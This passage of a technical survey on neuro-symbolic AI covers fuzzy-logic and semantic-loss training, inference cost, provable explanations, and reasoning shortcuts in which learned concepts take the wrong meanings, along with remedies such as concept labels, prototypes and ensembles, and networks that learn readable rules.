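DeepProbLog calculates the probability that a statement is true. *Logic Tensor Networks* (Badreddine, d'Avila Garcez and colleagues, 2020) instead uses fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be partly true. Fuzzy logic is better suited to statements such as "the applicant's income is high", which may be true to degree 0.7, than to statements that are either true or false, such as "this digit is a 3".

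There is more than one way to combine degrees of truth. *LTNtorch* (2024), a software implementation of the method, offers three versions of "and" and "or". In the product version, "and" multiplies the two degrees. In the Gödel version it takes the smaller one, and in the Łukasiewicz version it adds them and subtracts 1, with a minimum of 0. Treating the digit network's outputs as degrees of truth gives these results:

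| Sum | Probability | Product | Gödel | Łukasiewicz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| 12 | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 17 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.00 |

All four logics rank 7 first, but a reader has to know which one produced "12: 0.1" to interpret the number. The wording of a rule can also affect the number. In the product version, a statement that is true to degree 0.8 becomes true only to degree 0.64 if a programmer writes it twice, joined by "and", although the repetition adds no meaning.

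Rules about all cases need an average. If uᵢ is the degree to which case i satisfies a rule, Logic Tensor Networks commonly calculate:

truth of "for all" = 1 − ((1/n) × Σ (1 − uᵢ)ᵖ)^(1/p)

Suppose three applicants satisfy a rule fully and a fourth satisfies it only to degree 0.2. The rule then holds for all four to degree 0.8 if p = 1 and 0.6 if p = 2, since a higher p is stricter. A bank could therefore report a high overall score for a rule that its system badly broke for the fourth applicant.

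The more important difference between Logic Tensor Networks and DeepProbLog is how they use rules. *NeuPSL* (2022) describes learning in Logic Tensor Networks as optimising under logical constraints "relaxed into a loss function". In *Neuro-Symbolic Learning for Predictive Process Monitoring via Two-Stage Logic Tensor Networks* (2026), "approved" is a predicate of loan applications, and a neural network calculates its truth directly. The rules help to train this network, but they do not derive its output from other symbols. A developer can still calculate how far the output for one applicant satisfies a given rule, which is a useful check on the decision but does not explain why the network made it.

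### Rules that leave no trace

With *semantic loss*, the rules are purely a training aid. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge*, start with a network whose outputs are probabilities and a rule α that the outputs should obey. They consider every way of setting the outputs to true or false, and add up the probabilities of those that satisfy the rule:

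semantic loss ∝ −log Σ P(x), over all settings x that satisfy α

Suppose a network has separate outputs for "approve" and "refuse", and the rule is that exactly one of them is true. If the outputs are 0.6 and 0.7, the probability of satisfying the rule is 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.46, which gives a loss of 0.78. If they are 0.1 and 0.9, the probability is 0.82 and the loss falls to 0.20. Developers multiply this loss by a weight and add it to the network's usual loss.

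Calculating semantic loss does not require the correct answer, so the network can also learn from unlabelled examples. On handwritten digits with only 100 labels, Xu and colleagues used it to raise accuracy from 78.5% to 98.4%. With all the labels, it made almost no difference. Unlike fuzzy logic, semantic loss gives the same result for any two logically equivalent rules.

Semantic loss and DeepProbLog use much the same mathematics. Both add up the probabilities of all the cases that satisfy a logical formula, and Manhaeve and colleagues note that both compile the formula into the same kind of diagram. But DeepProbLog runs the rules each time it answers a question, whereas a network trained with semantic loss answers without them. A bank that used semantic loss to train its network on the 30% rule could check whether a refusal agreed with the rule, but agreement would not show that income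 was the reason for the refusal.

### Too many derivations

Keeping the rules in use requires extra computation. Adding up the probabilities of all the cases in which an answer holds is called weighted model counting. Doing it exactly is #P-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as counting the solutions to any problem whose solutions are easy to check, and no known method is fast in every case. Marra and colleagues add that a compiled circuit is quick to evaluate for its size, but its size can grow exponentially with the size of the formula.

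Computing time differs widely even on small tasks. Manhaeve and colleagues report that preparing and compiling a question took an average of 0.01 seconds for digit addition and 1.3 seconds for a simplified poker game, although the system can reuse a compiled circuit when only the images change. Sinha and colleagues compared DeepProbLog with Scallop, which can keep only the most probable derivations. Their training times were similar on digit addition, but on a question about coloured shapes in a picture, DeepProbLog took 755 milliseconds per training example and Scallop took 13.

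An answer can also have too many derivations for a person to read. Two digits can add up to 9 in ten ways, four digits can add up to 18 in 670 ways, and six digits can add up to 27 in 55,252 ways. A circuit can handle these sums efficiently by reusing partial results. A person could read just the most likely derivation, but it may account for only a small share of the probability. Even a single derivation can be too long to follow if it has thousands of steps.

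Approximate methods reduce the computation, but they may change the answer. In the payslip example, approval had one derivation with a probability of 0.4, and refusal had two, with 0.35 and 0.25. A system that kept only the most likely derivation of each outcome would compare 0.4 with 0.35 and approve the loan, whereas exact inference would compare 0.4 with the refusal total of 0.6 and refuse it. The trace would accurately describe the approximate calculation, even though the bank's rule and the network's probabilities together imply refusal.

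Marra and colleagues describe some safer approximations that calculate guaranteed upper and lower bounds and stop when these are close enough. In the digit example, a program that had found only 3 + 4 could establish that 7 has a probability of at least 0.72. All other sums would share at most 0.28, so it could stop there with the right answer and a correct reason. Other developers train a second neural network to imitate the symbolic calculation. Repeated questions then take much less computation, but the result comes from a network rather than from the rules, so the rules can serve only as a post-hoc explanation.

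### Proving which pixels mattered

Even a short, exact trace goes back only as far as the symbols the network produces. Methods for studying neural networks can examine how the network produced them, and a hybrid system's rules can reduce the work this takes. Paul and colleagues first use the rules to find which symbols need explaining.

In one example, the system reads two handwritten binary numbers, 000 and 101, and decides whether the first is greater than the second. It answers no. A solver looks for a smallest set of digits that guarantees this answer and finds two: the first number begins with 0 and the second with 1. The first number can therefore be at most 3 and the second must be at least 4, whatever the other four digits are. Only the images of these two digits need further explanation.

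For each of the two images, the method then discards pixels one at a time until it has an abductive explanation, a minimal set of pixels that guarantees the network's reading. Together with the rule, these pixels guarantee the answer. The combined explanation is minimal only if the network reads each image separately, so the method would not directly suit a network that reads a whole payslip at once.

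Paul and colleagues tested this on binary numbers, strings of digits and the Pac-Man puzzle about the shortest path past the ghosts. In the puzzle, the rules narrowed the explanation to between four and five of the 25 cells on average. The final explanation contained about 16% of the pixels and took just over eight minutes to compute. SHAP, the tool that scores each feature's influence, picked out about 70% of the pixels when applied to a purely neural network for the same puzzle. The researchers could not compute guaranteed explanations for the purely neural networks because these had to be much larger to reach similar accuracy.

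The comparison is not exact, because SHAP does not try to guarantee the output, but it shows that dividing the work between a small network and explicit rules can make a proof feasible. The researchers got a much worse result when they applied SHAP to the hybrid as if it were a single opaque model. Explaining one puzzle took almost 21 hours, and the important pixels were scattered over every cell.

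A guaranteed set of pixels is far from the reasons people give for reading a digit as a 3. The set also depends on the order in which the program tries to discard pixels. If it starts at the top left, most of the surviving pixels will be towards the bottom. Paul and colleagues got clearer pictures by discarding dark pixels and those near the edges first, but they judged the results themselves and did not test them on users. The proof would be equally valid if the network had misread the digit.

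### Two reviews with different verdicts

Zhang and Sheng sorted 191 studies into five classes and found smaller gains in explainability than expected. They based the classes on whether people can read the representation that passes between the network and the symbolic part, and whether they can follow the decision itself. The lowest class includes a system that recognises handwritten digits and adds them by explicit rules, much like the exercise above.

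The three studies in the top class all use logical neural networks, in which each neuron stands for part of a logical formula and outputs a range of truth values. But the examples Zhang and Sheng describe in this class mostly learn from facts already in symbolic form. A related system that has to extract its features from text with a deep network is two classes lower. The studies in the top class therefore seem to avoid the problem of perception rather than solve it. Zhang and Sheng also conclude that the new loss functions several papers proposed for hybrids did not make the models more interpretable. One would expect this if the rules are absent when the system decides.

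Michel--Délétie and Sarker seem much more positive. They searched more than 10,000 papers from leading conferences in 2021 and 2022 and selected 54 that used symbolic methods to make AI more trustworthy, nearly all by making it more interpretable. They set aside the systems that learn rules, which they consider inherently interpretable, and classified 34 of the others. Twenty-four were interpretable by design, eight offered post-hoc explanations, and two were hard to place.

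The two reviews disagree mostly because they included different papers and used different criteria. Michel--Delétie and Sarker included only papers in which trustworthiness was a central aim, and they counted a system as interpretable by design if part of its decision process was structured and understandable. Zhang and Sheng covered hybrids built for any purpose and marked a system down if any important part was opaque. The digit adder could therefore count as interpretable by design under the first criterion and still be marked down under the second.

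Neither review shows that the explanations work. Michel--Delétie and Sarker found that papers seldom assessed whether an explanation matched the actual decision process, and they cite only five with user studies. They also warn that hybrids are not always interpretable, and that making them so often requires giving the symbols a strong role in the steps leading to the final output. DeepProbLog gives symbols that role, but semantic loss does not.

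Marra and colleagues' position paper of November 2026 offers a more precise test than either review. Its first condition for being interpretable by design is that the symbolic reasoning has limited complexity. Adding two digits meets this condition, but a sum with 55,252 derivations probably does not.

The second condition, that the network and the rules give the symbols the same meanings, is harder to check, because a trace looks the same whether or not "3" stands for threes. Marra and colleagues compare the layer of symbols to a *concept bottleneck model*, a neural network that predicts human-labeled concepts and then derives its output only from them. The labels tie each concept to its name. A network that learns only from sums has no such labels and may learn any readings that give the correct sums.

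## Whether the symbols mean what their names say

A *reasoning shortcut* occurs when a hybrid gets the right answers using symbols that mean the wrong things. Shortcuts undermine the main advantage of a readable trace, because the reasons in the trace may be false.

### A car that stops for the wrong reason

The standard example is a self-driving car. Its perception layer receives a dashcam image and outputs two concepts, "pedestrian" and "red light". The reasoning layer has one rule:

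stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light; otherwise go

The developers label the training images "stop" or "go" but don't label the pedestrians and lights in them. As *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* explains, the network may learn to output "red light" for both pedestrians and red lights. The car still stops for both, so training has no error to correct.

Suppose the car stops for a woman crossing the road, and the trace lists a red light as the reason. The trace is faithful to the reasoning layer, since the symbol "red light" did trigger the rule, but there was no red light. Counting how often the car stops correctly would not reveal the mistake.

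Confusing pedestrians with red lights becomes dangerous when the rules change. Suppose the developers reuse the network in an ambulance, which may pass red lights in an emergency but must still stop for pedestrians. When someone steps onto the road, the network outputs "red light" and the ambulance drives on, even though the new rule is correct. A formal proof that the ambulance always stops for pedestrians would not prevent this, because the proof would cover only the symbol "pedestrian", which the network never outputs.

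A bank could have the same problem. Suppose every loan in its training data had monthly repayments of 800 euros, so the 30% rule required an income of about 2,667 euros. A network trained only on the decisions could read every payslip as either 2,000 or 3,000 euros and still get every decision right. The system would correctly reject an applicant who earns 2,500, but it would give their income as 2,000. If the bank then offered a loan with repayments of 500 euros, which requires an income of about 1,667, the system would wrongly approve someone who earns 1,500, because it would read their payslip as 2,000. The bank can avoid this with little extra work if it already has the incomes in its records and can train the network on them. With dashcam images, somebody usually has to add the labels by hand.

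### A proof with two bits

The simplest case needs only two bits and the XOR rule, which outputs 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they are the same. The inputs are images of handwritten 0s and 1s. Suppose the network reads every 0 as a 1 and every 1 as a 0:

| True bits | Correct answer | Bits the network reads | System's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 1, 1 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0, 1 | 1 |
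| 1, 1 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |

Flipping both bits never changes whether they differ, so (1 − a) XOR (1 − b) = a XOR b. The system therefore gets every answer right even though the network misreads every image. More training examples would not help, because the table already covers every possible case.

The general definition has the same form. Let g be the true concepts in an input, β the rules that turn concepts into an answer, and α the *remapping* from the true concepts to the ones the network outputs. In the example above, α swaps 0 and 1. A remapping is a reasoning shortcut if it changes at least one combination of concepts but preserves every answer in the training data:

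β(α(g)) = β(g), for every combination g in the training data

Every shortcut is an unintended optimum of the training problem because it minimizes the error on the answers, just as the intended reading does. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* shows that this remains true even with infinite data.

If a network can learn any remapping, we can easily count the shortcuts in small problems. Two bits give four possible inputs, and the network could map each to any of the four, which makes 4⁴ = 256 remappings. Under XOR, 00 and 11 share an answer, so the network can map each to either one without changing the answer. The same is true of 01 and 10. That leaves 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 remappings that preserve every answer, of which one is correct and 15 are shortcuts.

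The driving rule is worse because three of the four combinations of "pedestrian" and "red light" mean "stop". Each can be read as any of the three, so 3³ = 27 remappings preserve every answer. If the developers add a third concept, "green light", and let the car go only when the light is green and there is no pedestrian or red light, seven of the eight combinations mean "stop", and 7⁷ = 823,543 remappings preserve every answer. Most of them are bizarre and training may never reach them, but minimizing the error on the answers does not favor the correct one.

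A network can also mix shortcuts, for example by giving "pedestrian" and "red light" a probability of one half each. In systems based on probabilistic logic, such as DeepProbLog, every mixed shortcut is a blend of remappings of the kind counted above, so a task without such remappings has no mixed shortcuts either.

### Rules, data, loss and architecture

Four things determine which shortcuts are possible, and one is the rules. A shortcut is possible only when different concepts lead to the same answer. If the answer is 2a + b for two bits a and b, each pair of bits gives a different answer, so there are no shortcuts. If the answer is "a or b", three of the four pairs give the same answer.

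The *training data* matter because a shortcut only has to work on the examples in them. Suppose a digit adder has two training examples, 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. The network could read 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 1 and 2 as 4, and still get both sums right. Adding two more examples, 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8, would prevent this. The first forces the network to read 5 correctly, and therefore also 4, since 4 + 5 = 9. With 5 fixed, the second forces it to read 3 correctly, and therefore also 2, since 3 + 2 = 5.

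Developers can add penalties to the *loss* besides the one for wrong answers, such as a penalty when a second network cannot redraw the input from the concepts. A perception layer that read both 2 and 5 as "4" would then be penalized, because the second network would receive the same concept for both digits and could not redraw each one correctly.

The network's architecture limits which remappings it can learn. A network that processes both images of a sum together can learn to swap the two digits, since 3 + 4 equals 4 + 3, but one that processes each image separately cannot.

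These conditions explain why the full digit-addition exercise is safe. If the network reads each image separately and the training data include pairs of identical digits, it can get the right sum for two copies of a digit d only by reading each as d. Identical pairs do not help with XOR, because 0 and 0 give the same answer as 1 and 1. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* describes a 2023 proof that, in tasks like digit addition, the error on the digits disappears as the error on the sums does. With two digits, the proof bounds the digit error by a multiple of the square root of the sum error, so the digit error could still be much larger when the sum error is small.

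Changing the toolkit does not solve the problem. DeepProbLog, Logic Tensor Networks and semantic loss handle uncertain concepts differently, but when the network's concept predictions are certain, all three produce the same conclusions from the same rules. They therefore share every shortcut in which those predictions are certain.

Developers can check a task for shortcuts before they train anything. *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2024) introduced countrss, a program that writes the conditions on α as a logical formula and counts its solutions. For rules on three bits, with all eight inputs in the training data, it finds 6 solutions for AND and 24 for XOR. The paper calls all of these shortcuts, but each total includes the intended solution, so the true numbers are 5 and 23.

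A short calculation confirms this. The program assumes that each output bit depends on a different input bit, so there are six possible orders. For each bit, the network can keep the value, flip it, always output 0 or always output 1. AND gives the right answers only if the network keeps all three values, in any order, which makes six solutions. XOR also gives the right answers if the network flips any two of the bits, so there are four choices for each order and 24 solutions in total.

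With only one training example, the total for XOR rises to 192. The total for AND rises to 48 if the example's answer is 1 and to 336 if it is 0. An answer of 1 is more informative because it means all three bits are 1.

Such checks become difficult for large tasks. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) proves that deciding whether a task is free of shortcuts is coNP-complete, which means that no known method can quickly confirm this for every shortcut-free task. Finding the smallest set of changes that would remove the shortcuts is also hard. Checking that the network cannot swap any two concepts is not enough, because it may still be able to rotate three or more, reading A as B, B as C and C as A.

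Some solutions are even simpler than a swap. Marra and colleagues describe a three-image version of digit addition in which the only training signal is that the first two digits must add up to the third. The network can satisfy this by reading every image as 0, since 0 + 0 = 0. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) treats such trivial solutions as a separate kind of shortcut. For example, a network can satisfy the rule "if there is a pedestrian, stop" by never outputting "pedestrian". Trivial solutions are a particular risk when developers have few labelled examples and rely on the rules for most of the training signal.

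### How often it happens

A shortcut that is possible in theory may not appear in practice, so Bortolotti and colleagues built rsbench, a set of test tasks for comparing the network's concepts with the true ones. They trained five kinds of system ten times each and measured F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and penalise both missed cases and false alarms.

One task, MNAdd-EvenOdd, is digit addition with training pairs restricted to two even digits or two odd digits. This leaves room for shortcuts even if the network reads the images separately. If 0 and 6 only appear together, for example, the network can read both as 3 and still get the right sum. In another task, the system uses 21 concepts, such as "red light" and "pedestrian", to decide which of four actions are allowed in computer-generated traffic scenes. The researchers also tested the driving systems under changed rules that let an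 ambulance run red lights.

| System | Digits: answers | Digits: concepts | Driving: answers | Driving: concepts | Driving: answers under changed rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 0.94 | 0.06 | 0.80 | 0.49 | 0.62 |
| Logic Tensor Networks | 0.66 | 0.05 | 0.82 | 0.46 | 0.72 |
| Concept bottleneck model | 0.89 | 0.44 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.45 |
| Plain neural network | 0.57 | 0.07 | 0.93 | 0.44 | 0.47 |
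| Network built on CLIP | 0.62 | 0.04 | 0.90 | 0.43 | 0.81 |

DeepProbLog's digit results show the problem most clearly. It got almost all the sums right but almost all the digits wrong. It used only about half of the ten digits, even though its loss included a term that rewards the network for using a variety of them. A user who read the traces would have seen correct additions of digits that were not in the pictures.

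In the driving task, the hybrids' concepts were hardly more accurate than the plain network's, scoring 0.46 to 0.49 against 0.44. Even this small difference is uncertain, because the plain network has no concept outputs and the researchers had to estimate its concepts with a *probe*, a simple classifier trained on the network's internal activity. They warn that the probe is not always reliable and may underestimate what the network has learned. The written rules therefore gave the hybrids a readable trace but did not make the concepts in it much more accurate.

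The results under changed rules are somewhat more favourable to the hybrids. DeepProbLog lost 18 points and Logic Tensor Networks 10, while the plain network lost 46. Hybrids should have this advantage, because a developer can replace their rules, while a plain network has no separate rules to replace. But some of the difference may come from earlier training, since the hybrids' perception layers had already been trained on a large collection of photographs and the plain network started from scratch. The network built on CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, had no written rules, yet it did best under the changed rules, losing only 9 points.

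The hybrids' concepts also scored low when Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025) repeated the digit task in *Right for the Right Reasons*. DeepProbLog's concepts scored 0.04 on the digits and 0.08 on real dashcam images. Logic Tensor Networks and semantic loss scored 0.05 and 0.04 on the digits.

### Labelling the concepts

The most direct remedy is to label the concepts in some or all of the training images, as in a concept bottleneck model. Training then reduces two errors at once:

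total loss = error on the answers + w × error on the concepts

The number w sets how much the concepts count. The last part of the model often turns the concepts into an answer with a single layer, which multiplies each concept by a weight and adds the results. A hybrid can use the same kind of labels and keep its written rules.

In rsbench, a modest number of labels helped. The concept bottleneck model had labels for nine important concepts in about 700 driving scenes, and its concept score of 0.61 was the highest of the five models. But its answer score of 0.60 was the lowest. Bortolotti and colleagues think its last layer was too simple for the traffic rules. A hybrid would not have that weakness, because its rules can be as complex as the task requires.

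People can also correct the concepts when the system is in use. Suppose a concept bottleneck model computes a score for stopping:

score = 4 × pedestrian + 4 × red light − 2

The car stops if the score is above 0. If the network outputs 0.1 for "pedestrian" and 0.2 for "red light", the score is −0.8 and the car goes. A person who sees a pedestrian in the image can change the "pedestrian" value to 1, which raises the score to 2.8, so the car stops.

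Correcting a concept by hand works only if the last layer uses the concept as its name suggests. In a concept bottleneck model, that layer's weights are also learned, so both the concepts and the way the model uses them can be wrong. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* calls these errors *joint reasoning shortcuts*, and there can be far more of them than ordinary reasoning shortcuts. Suppose a car brakes when its model's score is positive. Without concept labels, the network learns to output 1 for "pedestrian" when the road is empty and 0 when someone is on it, and the last layer learns the score 2 − 4 × pedestrian. The car brakes exactly when it should. But if a person sees a pedestrian and corrects the 0 to a 1, the score falls from 2 to −2 and the car drives on.

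A hybrid with fixed rules avoids this danger, because "pedestrian" in the written rule always counts as a reason to stop. Even in such a hybrid, a correction by itself fixes only one decision. When the last layer is learned, labels solve only part of the problem, because a model with accurate concepts can still learn the wrong rules.

### Concept scores that carry other information

Even a correctly labelled concept can carry information beyond what its name describes. Researchers call this *leakage*. It can happen because the network usually outputs a score between 0 and 1 for each concept rather than a yes or no, and the next layer can use the exact score.

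Suppose a bank's model uses the concept "steady job", and two applicants both have steady jobs. The network outputs 0.95 for the first but 0.80 for the second, because the second lives in a district where more people have defaulted. Both scores round to "yes", so an ordinary accuracy measure would count both as correct. But if the last layer has learned to approve only scores above 0.9, the second applicant is refused because of the district. An explanation that lists "steady job: yes" for both would hide that reason.

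Leakage also distorts corrections. If a clerk changed 0.80 to 1 to confirm that the second applicant has a steady job, the model would approve the loan. The clerk might conclude that the 0.80 had reflected uncertainty about the job, when the change had erased the information about the district.

Developers can reduce leakage by rounding each score to 0 or 1 before it reaches the last layer. This may lower accuracy if the named concepts leave out something that matters, which is often why training led the network to encode extra information in the scores. Rounding does not remove all leakage, because the network can still get some concepts wrong in a pattern that carries other information. Written rules leave less room for leakage because training cannot adapt them to a hidden signal, but the network can still raise or lower a probability for reasons unrelated to the concept.

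### The cost of labels, and labels from other models

Labelling takes a lot of work when there are many concepts. The real driving dataset has 16,082 training images and 21 concepts, so a complete set requires about 338,000 labels. Even that may not be enough, because a network that processes the whole image at once can learn the right concepts for every labelled combination and the wrong ones for the rest. With 21 yes-or-no concepts, there are about two million combinations, although many of them never occur on a road. Processing each object separately reduces the number of labels needed, because what the network learns about pedestrians then applies whatever else is in the picture, but the system first has to find the objects.

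Developers can instead get the labels from a vision-language model, which is trained on images and text. Marra and colleagues describe "label-free" concept bottleneck models, which use such models to propose named concepts and connect them to the network's internal activity. This should help because matching millions of pictures with captions requires a model to distinguish red from blue and a cone from a cube, and exposes it to pedestrians in far more settings than one driving dataset contains.

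The names can still be wrong, because the vision-language model's mistakes carry over to the concepts. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* cites tests from 2025 in which such models failed to identify some basic visual concepts. It also cites a study in which language models wrote both the concepts and a program to solve a task, and reached high accuracy with symbols that did not match the input. Models have improved since then and probably make fewer such mistakes, but each concept still needs checking. A bank or carmaker could do this with a few hundred human labels used only for testing, far fewer than training might require.

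Another way to use fewer labels is to let the network learn concepts without them and name the concepts afterwards. This corrects swapped names, as when the network reads every 4 as an 8 and every 8 as a 4, but it can't separate concepts the network has merged, such as pedestrians and red lights.

### Remedies that need few labels or none

Andolfi and Giunchiglia found a way to make each label count for more. Their network turns every image into a point in an abstract space. For each concept, the program averages the points of the labelled examples to get a *prototype*. A new image with point z then gets the concept c, whose prototype is m_c, with a probability that depends on the distance between them:

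P(c) = exp(−‖z − m_c‖²) / (the sum of the same expression over all the concepts)

If an image's squared distance is 1 to the prototype for "3" and 3 to the prototype for "8", and there are no other options, the probability that it is a 3 is 0.88. The rules still influence training, but the prototypes keep the concepts from shifting. In an ordinary network, a few labels affect only the labelled images, and the training signal from thousands of unlabelled ones can shift the concepts away from their meanings.

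With just one labelled image per digit, this raised DeepProbLog's concept score on the restricted digit task from 0.04 to 0.96. Ordinary training on the same labelled images, together with more than 150 altered copies, reached only 0.55. The researchers also tested three older remedies. One was the penalty for concepts from which a second network cannot redraw the image. Another rewarded the network for spreading its outputs over all the concepts, and the third labelled every 4 and 9 in the data. These are the concept scores:

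| Remedy | DeepProbLog | Semantic loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redrawing the image | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Spreading the outputs | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.55 |
| Labels for every 4 and 9 | 0.01 | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| All three together | 0.98 | 0.35 | 0.95 |
| Prototypes | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.95 |

None of the older remedies was enough by itself, but combining them worked well for two of the three systems. The combination helps because each remedy excludes different shortcuts. Redrawing the image prevents the network from merging two digits but not from swapping them. Labels for 4 and 9 prevent shortcuts between those two digits but may still allow them among the others.

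The results on real dashcam images were much weaker. With 126 labelled images, prototypes raised DeepProbLog's concept score only from 0.08 to 0.16, and scores varied so much between runs that even this gain is uncertain. Unlike handwritten digits, traffic scenes do not form neat groups, since a single image may contain a pedestrian, a red light and several cars. Prototypes also depend on having a labelled example of every concept. In a task with coloured shapes, DeepProbLog's concept score fell from 0.94 to 0.65 when one concept had no labelled example, and to 0.42 when two had none.

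Developers can also change the rules or add tasks. In the driving example, they can add the rule that a light is never red and green at once. If the training data include images of people crossing in front of a green light, a network that outputs "red light" for pedestrians will then break the rule on those images. Developers can't add such a rule to digit addition, because adding a constraint to arithmetic would change what it means.

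An extra task can help rule out shortcuts. In the example with only two sums, 4 + 5 and 3 + 2, the developers could also require the products, 20 and 6, which would exclude most shortcuts. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* presents this as enough to exclude all of them, but a network that swapped 4 with 5 and 2 with 3 would still get both sums and both products right. To rule that out, the developers would also have to ask the network which digit in each pair is larger.

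Other methods have weaker guarantees. *Contrastive learning* trains the network to give slightly altered copies of an image the same concepts and different images different ones. This discourages the network from merging concepts but does not ensure that each concept matches its name. *Smoothing* stops the network from becoming too certain of any concept. This prevents a confident shortcut, but the network can still split its probability between two wrong readings that lead to the right answer. Combining many remedies makes training harder, and some conflict. Smoothing, for example, works against labels, which push the network towards certainty.

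*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* compares the evidence for ten remedies. Researchers had tested four of them, including concept labels and prototypes, on the real driving data, and none removed every shortcut. The remedies that work on digits are not yet good enough for a system that has to recognise pedestrians.

### Systems that report doubt about their concepts

If developers cannot remove a shortcut, they can at least try to show the user which concepts it affects. An ordinary hybrid does not show this. A network that outputs "red light" for pedestrians usually assigns that label very high confidence, because the resulting decisions are always right.

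BEARS, a method from 2024, trains several perception networks instead of one. Each has to get the answers right, but an extra term in the loss pushes them to reach those answers through different concepts. One network might output "red light" for every pedestrian and red light, while another outputs "pedestrian" for both. The system averages their outputs, so an image of a pedestrian would get a probability of 0.5 for each concept, and the user would know not to rely on either. If labelling green lights differently would cause mistakes, the networks will all label them the same way and the averaged probability will stay high.

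The explanation then becomes "the car stopped for a pedestrian or a red light, and the system cannot determine which". This explanation is accurate, and the ambulance's developers would also learn from it that the network is not safe to reuse.

The system has to average the networks' complete readings rather than average each concept separately. If a single network gave each of the two concepts a probability of 0.5 and treated them as independent, the probability that neither was present would be 0.25, and the probability of stopping would fall to 0.75. In BEARS, every network detects at least one concept that requires stopping, so the probability stays at 1. Many hybrids treat the concepts as independent to save computation. For most kinds of rules, this prevents a single network from being unsure which concepts are present while remaining sure of the decision.

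BEARS needs no concept labels, and five to ten networks are usually enough, but training them takes several times as much computation as training one. NeSyDM, a method from 2026, uses a single network that fills in the concepts step by step, using the earlier ones to predict the later ones. According to *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, NeSyDM's probabilities are at least as accurate as those of BEARS, and so are its concept predictions on unfamiliar data.

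Both methods can show where labels would be most useful, though neither gives the concepts their intended meanings. If the networks disagree about pedestrians but agree about green lights, people can label pedestrians first. In experiments with BEARS, this required fewer labels than relying on the uncertainty of a single network, which often assigns high confidence to the wrong concepts. Agreement is weaker evidence than disagreement because several networks may have learned the same shortcut, so developers still need some human labels to check whether a concept on which every network agrees has its intended meaning.

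## Systems that learn their own rules, and the case for simple models

In most of the hybrids described above, people wrote the rules, but often nobody knows the rules in advance. A bank may have records of 10,000 past loans and no agreed account of why some failed. Some researchers therefore build networks that learn rules from examples, in a form that people can read. Most of these networks work on tables whose columns already have names, such as "income". This largely avoids the problem of concepts with false meanings, but raises the question of why anyone would use a neural network for the task.

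### Units that compute AND and OR

An ordinary unit adds up its weighted inputs, and the total has no logical meaning. Perreault, Inoue and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Logic Networks for Interpretable Classification*, replace it with units that compute soft versions of AND and OR. Each input c is a number from 0 (false) to 1 (true), and each weight w lies between −1 and 1. A weight near 1 means that the unit requires the condition, a weight near −1 means that it requires the condition to be false, and a weight near 0 means that it ignores the condition. An AND unit multiplies together one factor for each input:

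factor = 1 − w × (1 − c), if w is positive

factor = 1 − |w| × c, if w is negative

Suppose an AND unit for refusing loans has a weight of 0.80 on "repayment above 30% of income", −0.65 on "has a guarantor" and 0.15 on "applied online". An applicant with high repayments and no guarantor, who applied at a branch, scores 1 × 1 × 0.85 = 0.85. The same applicant with a guarantor scores 1 × 0.35 × 0.85 = 0.30. The unit is hard to state as a rule because applying online also raises the score slightly. After training, a program rounds the weights to 1, −1 and 0, which turns the unit into the rule "refuse the loan if the repayment is above 30% of income and the applicant has no guarantor". The applicant now scores 1 without a guarantor and 0 with one.

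The full network has a layer of AND units, each of which becomes a rule, followed by an OR unit for each outcome, which is true if any of that outcome's rules is true. The network also learns the thresholds for numerical columns. Each finished rule has a probability based on how often the training cases it covers had the predicted outcome, so a bank could tell an applicant how reliable the rule had been.

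Perreault and colleagues tried this on the records of 400 people, some of whom had chronic kidney disease. They merged five trained networks and found four rules that together classify everyone correctly. This is one of them:

IF albumin is not 0 AND haemoglobin is below 14.9 grams AND packed cell volume is below 48.3, THEN the patient has chronic kidney disease.

Another rule is "if the patient has diabetes, then the patient has chronic kidney disease". Since the four rules make no mistakes on these records, every patient recorded as diabetic must also have had chronic kidney disease. A physician would know that this isn't true of diabetics in general and could delete the rule, whereas the same error would be very hard to spot in an ordinary network. Perreault and colleagues warn that a perfect score on so few patients does not prove the rules correct. They also selected the rules using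 the same 400 records. The separate networks had an average F1 score of 0.98 on patients held back from training.

### What rounding costs

Rounding changes the model, so the rules may give different answers from the network that learned them. The quickest method rounds each weight up or down depending on which side of 0.5 it falls. Perreault and colleagues instead round one weight at a time and keep whichever value gives the smaller error on the training data. This takes much longer but seems to work. On five datasets, the average F1 score was 0.946 before rounding, 0.941 after the quick method and 0.949 after the slow one. However, these were the five datasets on which their networks did best.

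*Logic of Hypotheses* (Bizzaro and Daniele, 2025) avoids the problem by changing the logic. A developer writes a formula with blanks and lists candidates for each blank, and training picks one candidate per blank. A bank could fix the 30% rule, for example, and let training choose a second ground for refusal from a list. Each candidate has a weight between 0 and 1, and the system ensures that exactly one weight per blank is above 0.5.

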